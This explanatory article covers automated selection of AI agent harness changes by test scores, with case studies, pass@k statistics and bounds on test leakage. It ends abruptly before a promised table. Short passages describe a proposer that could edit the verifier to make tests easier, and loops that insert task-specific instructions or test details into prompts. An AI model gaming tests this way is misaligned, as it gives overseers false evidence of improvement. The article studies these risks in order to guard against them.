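# Choosing changes to AI systems by automated test results

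## What is being selected, and by what test?

By itself, a language model only receives text and returns text. To repair a bug or book a flight, it needs other software around it: instructions, tools for reading files and running commands, some form of memory, and control code that feeds the result of each action back to the model until the job is done. Engineers call this software the harness, or scaffold, and they call the model and harness together an agent. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which changing the harness but not the model produced a sixfold difference in score on one benchmark.

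For most of their short history, people improved such agents by hand. An engineer read the logs, reworded a prompt or added a tool, and checked whether the agent improved. The same work can be done by a loop in which a program proposes a change, an automated test suite runs the changed agent, and the change stays if the score rises. Lee and colleagues think their version of this loop became practical only around early 2026, when coding models had become good enough to diagnose an agent's failures and rewrite its harness.

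The incumbent is the version that the loop currently keeps, and a candidate is a proposed new version. The proposer is the person, script or model that writes the candidates. The test suite consists of a set of tasks and a verifier. Each task has a starting situation and a condition for success, and the verifier is the automated check that turns one attempt at a task into a pass, a fail or a score. An acceptance rule determines from the results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, is to keep any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's. Terms vary between groups. For example, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for the verifier and "trial" for a single attempt.

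### How a coding task yields a pass or a fail

Coding is the usual testing ground because a computer can check code by running it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later tests. It collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects and selected 2,294 of them. Each selected change had resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the change, and must produce a patch, a list of edits to the code.

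One of these tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages. In a ticket on the project's public tracker, *Paginator just implement the `__iter__` function*, a user asked for a way to loop over the pages directly and suggested three lines of code to do it.

The verifier for this task applies the agent's patch and runs the project's unit tests, which are small programs that call code and compare the result with an expected value. The relevant test is in Debian's *tests.py*, a later copy of Django's test file. It builds a paginator from the list 1, 2, 3 with two items to a page, loops over it, and checks that the first page holds 1 and 2 and the second holds 3. This test fails without the new method. Nearby tests check behaviour that already worked. Ten items at four to a page should make three pages, and requesting a page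 past the end should raise an error.

Jimenez and colleagues count the issue as resolved only if the patch applies and all the tests for that task pass. The median task in their benchmark has 51 tests that check whether existing behaviour still works. There is no partial credit, so a patch that adds the loop correctly but breaks the page count fails just as an empty patch does. Any patch that yields the expected values passes, even if it has other faults.

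### One round of the loop

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a round in enough detail to follow from start to finish. One of its test suites consists of 64 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a terminal.

1. The incumbent attempts the tasks. The system saves a trace of each attempt: the messages, the commands, their output and the verifier's result.
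2. The system sorts the failures by cause, recording both what the verifier rejected and what the agent did to bring that about. Two attempts can both run out of time and still need different repairs.
3. The proposer, here the same model that does the tasks, reads the sorted failures along with notes on behaviour worth preserving and on edits already tried. It writes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. Each edit gives one candidate.
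4. Every candidate runs on the same tasks as the incumbent, under the same verifier.
5. The system compares pass counts on two groups of tasks. It keeps a candidate that gains on at least one group and loses on neither, and discards the rest.
6. The system merges the edits it has kept into a new incumbent. If no edit qualified, the old incumbent stays. Then the next round begins.

The edits can be simple. The first harness for the model MiniMax M2.5 instructed the agent to start by looking for the smallest relevant place to edit. A later version instructed it to work out which output file the task required and create a rough version early on. Another edit added a warning, after 50 tool messages, that the agent seemed to be stuck. On a task to count the tokens in a dataset, the original agent explored the data at length and stopped without writing an answer file, while the edited one wrote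 the file and read it back. Over the whole run, the pass rate rose from 42.2 to 53.9 percent without any change to the model's weights.

Some loops have no single current version to improve on. Lee and colleagues store every earlier harness on disk, with its scores and traces, and let the proposer build on any of them. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

### What may change and what has to stay fixed

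*Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes a progression in what such loops edit. Early ones rewrote the instruction prompt. Later ones reorganised the information the model sees at each step, then edited the workflow (which calls happen in what order), then the harness code as a whole, and in some cases the optimizer's own code.

A candidate can also be a new training recipe (the data, settings and code used to train a model) or a new checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved during training). Testing one candidate may then require a training run. The measure of improvement may also differ. The post *Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a fall in validation loss, the model's prediction error on data kept out of training, alongside a passed test and a higher benchmark score. However, most of the direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns changes to the harness around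 a fixed model.

Both versions in a comparison have to be tested with the same tasks, verifier and budget, whatever the loop edits. A proposer with write access to the verifier could raise the score by making the test easier. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict rule to harness changes. It fixes the available models, the task environments and the verifier, and treats a change to any of them as defining a different problem rather than producing a better candidate.

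The budget, which is easy to overlook, covers time limits, memory, processor power and the number of times the agent may call the model. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on machines with different resources and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the most and least generous setups, which is as large as many of the improvements a loop might report. Time limits affect the score directly because an attempt that runs out of time usually counts as a fail. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which describes another loop of this kind, extended the limit to one hour per task, so its pass rates are comparable only with others measured under that limit. A candidate can also score higher by using more computation, for instance by asking the model the same question five times and taking the majority answer. That may be a good change, but if a comparison ignores the extra computation, the gain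 will look like the result of better design.

### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

Even with all of this held fixed, two runs of the same agent rarely give the same results. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally by drawing at random from a list of likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Outputs still vary at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most likely token, because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests.

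*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from the Paginator task. The same agent ran twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then planned to search for the class, looked in one file, and inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, so the run failed. The other planned to check the source code, looked in a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

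A task therefore has a success rate for a given agent, and a single attempt gives only a rough reading of it. Three measures are in common use:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

An agent that succeeds on 75 percent of attempts at a task will pass at least once in three tries about 98 percent of the time, and will pass all three about 42 percent of the time. For k tries, the probability of passing at least once is called pass@k, and the probability of passing every time is called pass^k. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both by running each task m times and counting the successes, c. The estimate of pass@k for one task is 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of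 ways to choose b things out of a. For a task solved in 5 of 10 runs, pass@1 is 0.50, pass@2 is 0.78 and pass^2 is 0.22.

These measures can differ widely. One agent in their study had a pass@1 of 34.4 percent, a pass@5 of 52.9 percent and a pass^5 of 15.5 percent. Other groups have found similar instability. In *AgentLens* (2026), 15 of 32 test points passed in all five identical runs, one failed in all five, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time.

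Some of this averages out over a whole benchmark, but less than one might hope. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a more reliable subset of SWE-bench. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many papers still report pass@1 from a single run per task.

### Sixty against sixty-four

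Suppose that a loop has 100 tasks and runs each version once on every task. The incumbent passes 60 and the candidate passes 64. Behind those two totals lie four kinds of task:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 54 | 6 |
| Incumbent fails | 10 | 30 |

The two versions get the same result on 84 tasks, so those tasks don't show which version is better. The other 16 are discordant tasks, which one version passes and the other fails. The candidate passes ten of these and fails six.

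Greedy acceptance would keep the candidate, since 64 is more than 60. The rule in *Self-Harness* would keep it too, if neither of the rule's two groups of tasks showed a net loss. But a second run of the unchanged incumbent would also produce some discordant tasks, and with only 100 tasks, swings in the total would be roughly twice as wide as those Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500, other things being equal. The candidate may therefore be better, no different, or even slightly worse but lucky. A statistical test is needed to judge how much a split of ten to six should count. Separately, a user who depends on one of the six lost tasks gets a worse product even if the average has gone up.

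### Tasks for choosing and tasks for measuring

A loop can use tasks in three ways. The search set contains the tasks whose detailed results the proposer can see. The selection set contains the tasks whose score decides what the loop keeps. The held-out set is used only to measure the result.

Ursekar and colleagues divide the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into three separate sets. The proposer sees every trace from the 17 development tasks, but only an overall score for the 36 validation tasks. The remaining 36 tasks are used for a final test, which runs after the proposer has chosen its winner. Published labels do not always match how the tasks are used. Zhang and colleagues describe one of their two groups of tasks as held-out because the proposer never sees its traces, but that group is part of the selection set, since every candidate has to pass a check on it to be accepted.

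Developers often use a single set of tasks. In the standard loop, as *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the winner is the harness with the highest score on the search set. The central difficulty with this method is that the score used to pick the winner is also reported as progress. A harness can score highest because it is better or because it was lucky on that run, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

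Lee and colleagues openly state that they searched and reported on the same 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They call this standard practice and argue that the benchmark is too small and too expensive to split without weakening the signal that guides the search. Their best harness for the model Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.4 percent of the tasks, against 74.7 percent for the hand-built harness Terminus-KIRA, one of the two from which their search started. The difference is about one and a half tasks. They also inspected the evolved harnesses by hand and searched the code for text specific to individual tasks, which can expose a copied answer but cannot detect a lucky run. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 percent on the same benchmark, also after a search that used all 89 tasks.

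## How does this differ from tuning by hand and from training?

Developers can read test results and edit the harness themselves, let a rule use the results to choose between versions, or use them to train the model. For example, all three could start from the failed Paginator run in the previous section, in which the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place.

When an agent fails a test, a developer who tunes by hand reads the transcript to find out why. The agent may have edited the code before reading enough of it, so the developer adds an instruction to read the whole class first and runs the tests again. In automated selection, the failure lowers the candidate's total by one, and the acceptance rule may discard the candidate. In training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the failed attempt slightly less likely.

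Training on a verifier's results is a form of reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a common version. The model attempts each problem several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 8 of 32 attempts pass and each pass earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each fail as −0.25. The program then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every difference is zero and that problem has no effect on the weights.

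| | Tuning by hand | Automated selection | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the system from the tests | Whatever the developer learned from transcripts and wrote into the harness | One keep-or-discard decision per candidate, and much more if the proposer reads transcripts | Roughly one bit per attempt, spread over the weights |
| Versions tried | Usually a few | Tens to hundreds | The weights change at every step, often for thousands of steps |
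| Who can veto a change | The developer, before each edit | The acceptance rule, and a person if the loop includes a review | Nobody reviews single updates, but people can reject a finished checkpoint |
| Main cost | Engineers' time | Test runs for every candidate | Up to millions of attempts, plus hardware to update the weights |

A veto works differently for a harness edit than for a weight update because a harness edit is text or code, which a person can read, object to and reverse later. A weight update changes a very large number of values, and nobody can read them to find a reason to object. It also affects every system that uses the updated model, while a harness edit affects only the agents that use that harness.

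Automated search can also find harnesses that cost less to run than hand-engineered ones. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.232 per task over six benchmarks for the harnesses its search found, compared with $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-engineered ones. These figures don't include the cost of the search.

### How much of the tests can end up in the system

Information theory gives a way to compare these channels. One bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Suppose someone writes K candidates without seeing the tests, and a rule then picks one based on the test results. The tests affect the final system only through which of the K candidates is picked, so the choice conveys at most log2(K) bits. Choosing between two candidates conveys at most 1 bit, and choosing among 60 conveys at most about 5.9. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies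 the same bound to choosing among training runs, where picking one of eight conveys at most three bits.

A loop that works in rounds can take in somewhat more information, because each decision affects what the proposer writes next. Ten keep-or-discard decisions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible outcomes, so they convey up to 10 bits. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) makes this count for a loop that speeds up programs for graphics chips. After each round, that loop also gave the proposer detailed measurements on three test configurations. At 64 bits per measurement, ten rounds of three measurements come to 1,920 bits.

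Gallego also proves a limit on how far leaked bits can inflate a score. If the tests are a random sample of N tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and the proposer has received k bits about them, then with 95 percent probability the measured score exceeds the true one by no more than

r = √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N ).

With 100 tasks and 10 bits, r is 0.23, or 23 percentage points. This guarantee holds even for the worst possible proposer, so an ordinary loop should do better. With 100 tasks and 1,920 bits, r is about 2.6, which guarantees nothing because scores only run from 0 to 1.

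A proposer that reads full transcripts receives far more than 1,920 bits. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in their largest setting produces up to 10 million tokens of logs, compared with 2,000 to 26,000 tokens of context in earlier methods. Their proposer opens a median of 82 files per iteration in the most demanding setting. The harness's length is the main limit on what the proposer can copy into it. A random string of 20 letters holds 94 bits, so a single answer pasted into a prompt can add more information about the tests than choosing among 60 finished candidates can.

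Designers accept this risk because the transcripts help a great deal. On a set of text classification tasks, Lee and colleagues gave the proposer either scores and code alone, scores with written summaries, or full access to the transcripts. The median candidate reached 34.6 percent accuracy with scores and code alone, 34.9 percent with summaries, and 50.0 percent with full access. A rule that only keeps or discards changes uses no information about why a task failed, and the summaries apparently left out most of the useful information.

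A model in training learns little from each attempt but makes a great many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained on 5.3 million. Thinking Machines estimated that a model learns about one bit per attempt, so their run of 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems could absorb about 320,000 bits. The smallest set of trainable weights in that run had about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits, which was more than enough to store what the rewards conveyed.

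Bits measure how much a system can pick up about particular tests, but they are a poor guide to how much it will improve. Mao and colleagues trained a small model on prompts that contained a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens, and assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards carried no information about correct answers. Yet the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent, and picking that run takes at most five bits. The model presumably had the ability already, and those few bits were enough to find the run that had brought it out. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) gives the opposite example, in which training a model to imitate its own successful transcripts supplies far more bits per token than reinforcement learning but works less well in practice.

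### LangChain's changes by hand

In February 2026, LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, published a detailed account of manual tuning, *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026). It describes how the company's coding agent rose from 52.8 to 66.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a gain of about 12 of the 89 tasks, while the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed the same.

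This tuning was only partly done by hand, since agents did much of the reading. Several agents analysed failed runs in parallel, and another combined their findings and suggested changes. A person could then check and discuss the suggestions before the team changed the harness. Trivedy calls this human review helpful but not required, and warns that changes fitted to one task can cause failures on others.

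In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. The team added instructions to plan, build, test and fix, and control code that intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to check its work against the task. Other additions gave the agent a map of the surrounding directories at the start, warned it about the time left, and suggested a new approach after repeated edits to the same file.

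The team also adjusted how much the model reasoned. With the highest setting throughout, the agent often ran out of time and scored 53.9 percent. It scored 63.6 percent with the next setting down. The final version used the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one in between. This part of the gain depends on the benchmark's time limits, and Trivedy notes that real coding work usually has none. The total gain is larger than a lucky run would normally produce, but the post gives a score only for the 89 tasks that the team tuned on.

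### HARBOR: four manual rounds and an automated search

LangChain's account includes no automated search for comparison. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) includes one on the same benchmark. Its agent is a Python version of OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, running a small model, gpt-5.4-nano. Each candidate is a combination of on-off settings for the agent's optional features. A developer working with an AI agent first tuned it by hand in four rounds, A to D, adding features from published research. A program then searched the same combinations.

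| Version | Tasks passed, out of 89 |
|---|---|
| All optional features off | 15 |
| Manual round B: five features | 17 |
| Manual round C: B plus a self-check before answering | 13 |
| Manual round D: B plus three published techniques, without the self-check | 12 |
| Automated search: two features | 17 |

The causes of the losses were visible in the transcripts and logs. In round C, the model reviewed its own answers before submitting them, and most of its revisions turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The same technique had reportedly helped a stronger model. In round D, a feature shortened long tool outputs before the cache stored them, so the agent later retrieved summaries where it needed exact lines, and failed. Two more features in that round had no effect because of bugs. One saved lessons that never reached the next task, and the agent never called the other.

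The automated search used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts how untested combinations will do, tests a promising one and updates the predictions. The search took the equivalent of about 3.5 full test runs and selected a memory feature plus a feature that compresses old conversation. The memory feature never retrieved anything, so only compression was active.

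This choice only tied with the best manual round. Sengupta and Wang emphasise that it beat round D by five tasks, but D was the worst manual round. The search also began with the results of the manual rounds, so its cost leaves out much of the work it relied on. Over five full tests, each of a different pair of features, the search's choices passed 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks, an average of 16.6.

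The authors estimate that noise can move a single total by about three tasks either way. The gap between the bare harness and round B, which they call the one clear manual success, is within that margin, and so is the gap between the bare harness and the search's average. In the two tests that scored 15 and 19, the selected features never activated, so both were in effect reruns of the bare harness, which had originally scored 15. The case study is good evidence that adding features by hand can make an agent worse, but it doesn't show that automated search finds a better one.

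One clear advantage of the search was its monitoring. It checked whether each enabled feature had done anything, which exposed both bugs that the manual rounds had missed. A developer could run the same check, but nobody did in the four manual rounds.

### Why some teams keep a person in the loop

The developers of goose, an open-source coding agent, distrust the total score as a target. *Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how they use Terminal-Bench to look for patterns of failure. They usually test with a mid-range model because the strongest one would leave fewer failures to study. An agent compares a passing and a failing run of the same task and explains what made the difference. A person then reads several of these explanations, decides on the general lesson and asks the agent to implement it.

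The post describes two repairs that should help ordinary users. In some runs, goose had enough information to finish but kept exploring until it ran out of turns, so the developers now tell the model how many turns it has used. In another case, goose was using a programming library to inspect an image that the model could have looked at directly. The comparison led the developers to discover that they had accidentally deleted a tool for opening images from disk. Without a person involved, the loop might instead write a set of instructions for each benchmark task, which would raise the score without helping ordinary users.

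*Agents that remember* (2026) describes a similar routine that the internet company Cloudflare used to build a memory service for agents. An agent repeatedly ran benchmarks, looked for gaps and proposed solutions. A person then selected the proposals that seemed likely to generalise, and the agent made the changes. The team averaged several runs because results varied even at temperature 0, and used three benchmarks so that the product would not be tuned to just one.

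Neither team reports what the loop would have produced without the person, so these accounts show what experienced developers believe rather than how much the review adds. Trivedy's *Better Harness* (2026) gives a more specific reason for human review. It describes LangChain's later, more automated loop, which tests changes on held-out tasks before people review them. The reviewers often find instructions written for particular test tasks. Some of these don't lower the held-out score but waste tokens on every run, and a pass rate doesn't measure token use.

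### People overfit too, and they run out of time

Human review does not guarantee that a system won't overfit. Even *Self-improving agents still need humans* observes that public leaderboards fill up with harnesses fitted to the benchmark, often unintentionally. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more direct test on a benchmark of small interactive games. The benchmark's developers hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. The performance did not carry over. The developers also released a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying recorded human play, and they refuse to list public-set scores on their official leaderboard.

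Information can leak through people without anyone intending it. *ASIA* (2026), which describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems, points out that even careful researchers may let test results influence which method they choose, or may start from published methods that became popular because they did well on the same test data. The log2(K) bound doesn't cover a developer or a model that has spent weeks reading transcripts.

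Manual tuning is also limited by the number of possible combinations. The nine switches in the HARBOR study allow 512. One full test took about two hours and 1.5 million tokens, and the budget allowed five to ten tests a week, so trying every combination once would take one to two years. The complete harness has around 40 settings, or more than a trillion combinations. An automated search can't try them all either, but it can use each result to predict others and keep track of interactions that a developer would easily overlook.

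It is harder to tell how much better the untried combinations might be. *ReCreate* (2026) pooled the results of several human-designed harnesses running the same model. Together, the harnesses solved 184 issues, 37 of which the best single harness missed. Sengupta and Wang report a wider gap, with 81 of the 89 tasks passing under at least one configuration and 17 under the best manual one. Some of the gap in each case is luck, though both papers treat it as room for improvement. If one unchanged harness had a 19 percent chance of passing each task, about 92 percent of the tasks would pass at least once in a dozen runs. The true effect is smaller because real tasks differ in difficulty, but no single harness could pass every task in one run that passes at least once across many.

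The case for automation is strongest when each test is quick. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model for two days. It ran 700 experiments, about 15 an hour, and found 20 changes that shortened training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11 percent faster. At one full test per working day, the HARBOR team would have needed more than two and a half years to run 700 experiments.

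## How do the systems that run such loops work?

Published loops differ in what they edit, what information they give the proposer, how they score candidates and which version they return. Several systems from late 2026 try to avoid most of the testing, which had become the largest expense.

### Prompt optimizers: MIPROv2 and GEPA

Many programs call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each step. A program that answers questions from Wikipedia might have one prompt for summarising the first articles it finds and another for writing a second search query. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, a method for tuning all the prompts in such a program together. MIPROv2 is a later version.

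MIPRO edits the instruction in each prompt and the worked examples that go with it. It prepares all the options before the search starts. It gets examples by running the program on training tasks and keeping the inputs and outputs of runs that scored well. The proposer, a language model, writes the instructions using summaries of the data and the program's code, along with some of the successful examples. If each of two prompts has ten possible instructions and ten possible sets of examples, there are 10,000 combinations.

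Bayesian optimization, the technique from the HARBOR study, then chooses which combinations to try. MIPRO scores each one on a small random batch of tasks and updates its predictions. Every so often, it runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. It finally returns the best of these fully tested combinations, so a combination can't win just because one batch was easy. However, the pool of options never changes, so MIPRO can't use the scores to write better instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming.

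GEPA, from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, edits only the instructions but keeps writing new ones throughout the search:

1. GEPA splits the training tasks into a search set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompts on the selection set.
2. It picks an existing candidate as the parent, picks one of the parent's prompts to change, and runs the parent on a small batch from the search set.
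3. A model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any text the verifier produced, such as a compiler's error message. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The new candidate runs on the same small batch. If it does no better than its parent, GEPA discards it.
5. A candidate that does better runs on the whole selection set and joins the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

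Unusually, GEPA picks the parent in step 2 from candidates that have the best score on at least one task, even if their average is poor. Suppose the selection set has four tasks. Candidate A passes tasks 1, 2 and 3, B passes only task 4, and C passes tasks 1 and 2. GEPA rules out C as a parent because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. A is best on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B the rest of the time. B's average is only 25 percent, but it passes a task that A fails, and a descendant may combine their strengths.

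Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with a greedy rule that always picks the candidate with the highest average score. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points and the greedy rule raised it by 6.1. In the greedy search they illustrate, the loop found one good prompt early and did not improve it in the rest of the run.

The prompts grow a lot. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the starting prompt for the second search was one line, while GEPA's version fills most of a page. It includes an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the relevant subjects, as when a question is about the population of a whole region but the first article describes one small parish. It also includes a suggested query about the Madeira archipelago. That example probably came from a task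 in the search set, which is how details of particular tests get into a prompt.

The scores below are for the model GPT-4.1 Mini on held-out tasks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims against articles) | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
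| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

With the smaller Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9 and MIPROv2 raised it to 47.8. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 48.9, using 24,000 attempts per benchmark compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Reinforcement learning beat GEPA on AIME-2025, 38.0 to 32.0. GEPA used most of its attempts on the selection set, where they helped to choose between candidates but gave the proposer no feedback.

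### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for ordinary software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test suite.

The system edits the Python code of a coding agent but does not change the model. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each iteration, a parent agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, suggests a feature that would help, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The agent being improved therefore also proposes the changes. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks will also get better at reprogramming itself.

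Scoring happens in stages, so that weak candidates don't use up the budget. A new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200, if it passes over 40 percent of the first 60 and ranks in the top two so far.

The loop archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, with odds that rise with its score and fall with the number of children it already has. At the end, the researchers take the best-scoring agent in the archive. In the SWE-bench run, two of that agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents, so a loop that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

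After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set. The agent had acquired tools for viewing selected lines and replacing short passages. It had also started making several attempts at each task and having a model choose the best one, so part of the gain comes from using more computation per task.

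Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the loop without an archive, and it did worse. This version always built on the latest working agent, even when that agent scored badly, so it made no use of the scores. The experiment therefore shows that keeping an archive works better than accepting every working change, but not whether it works better than greedy acceptance.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

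The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked whether such parents have better descendants. Using finished search trees from the Darwin Gödel Machine and an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations across two benchmarks were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match.

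Their own system edits the same kind of agent code with the same style of proposer, but it judges a parent by the combined pass rate of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 18 of 60, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its children pass 33 of 60. A scores higher than B, but the combined pass rate is 37.5 percent for A and its children and 52.5 percent for B and its children, so the loop will usually build on B.

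The loop chooses each parent partly at random, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a number from a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible pass rate is. The curve's two parameters are one plus the number of tests the agent's family has passed and one plus the number it has failed. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A family with few tests has a wide curve, so its agents sometimes get the highest draw. As the budget runs down, the system narrows all the curves and so chooses the agents with the best records more often.

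The system also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing one that keeps failing. It makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. By that rule, 800 tests allow about 55 agents, or 14 to 15 tests each on average. With so few tests per agent, a high pass rate may just be luck, so the system accounts for the amount of testing when it chooses the final version. It ranks agents by a chosen percentile of each agent's curve of likely pass rates. At the 5th percentile, for example, an agent that passed 45 of 60 tasks gets about 65 percent, and one that passed all 3 of its tasks gets 47 percent.

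The family score matched later success better than an agent's own score did, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant. But these correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the family score's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41. Each correlation also comes from a different search tree. Finally, random error in a score lowers its correlation with later success. Pooling a family's results reduces that error by giving more tests per estimate, which would help even if an agent's true ability predicted its descendants' success well.

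With 800 tests and cheaper models than in the Darwin Gödel Machine's original run, the new system improved from 40.0 to 56.7 percent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and from 20.3 to 30.5 percent on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 and 27.1 percent from the same starting scores. On the 60 tasks, that is 34 passes against 32, too small a difference to show which system is better. The new system clearly used less processor time, at 517 hours against 1,231 on SWE-bench and 347 against 2,385 on Polyglot, partly because it makes and tests agents in parallel. In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, its score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

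*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes what the proposer sees. In the earlier systems, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. This system can also show the proposer the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring fault from an accident, or show how an agent from another branch handled the same task. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8 to 93.3 percent.

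### Meta-Harness, Self-Harness and AlphaEvolve

In Meta-Harness, the proposer can open the files of every earlier candidate. Each candidate is a harness, written as a single Python file that controls prompts, retrieval, memory and the order of steps. The proposer is Claude Code, a ready-made coding agent, running Opus 4.6. It looks through the files with ordinary search commands and decides whether to patch an old harness or write a new one. In the most demanding setting, it referred to more than 20 earlier candidates in each iteration.

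A new harness must pass a quick check that it runs before the loop scores it on the search set. When accuracy isn't the only goal, the loop returns every harness that no other harness beats on both accuracy and the amount of text the model has to read. These harnesses are run on held-out tasks at the end if the benchmark is large enough to have any.

In an experiment with three text classification datasets, Lee and colleagues' search found a harness that reached 48.6 percent accuracy on held-out tasks, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed harness. It added 11,400 tokens to the model's input, while the hand-designed one added 50,800. Other automated methods with the same number of evaluations scored more than 10 points lower. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, one harness from the search raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that the search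 had not used.

Self-Harness gives its proposer less to read but checks each edit more strictly. Under its two-group rule, an edit that gains five passes in one group and loses one in the other fails, even though the total rises by four. This rule is meant to catch regressions, where an edit fixes one thing but breaks another. Zhang and colleagues run each harness twice on every task and compare the combined counts. The check has a gap, because the loop tests edits separately and then merges the ones that pass. In the published algorithm, the merged harness becomes the current version without having to pass the check itself, and the loop returns the last current version when it ends.

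The table gives overall pass rates before and after, in percent. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, such as email and shopping.

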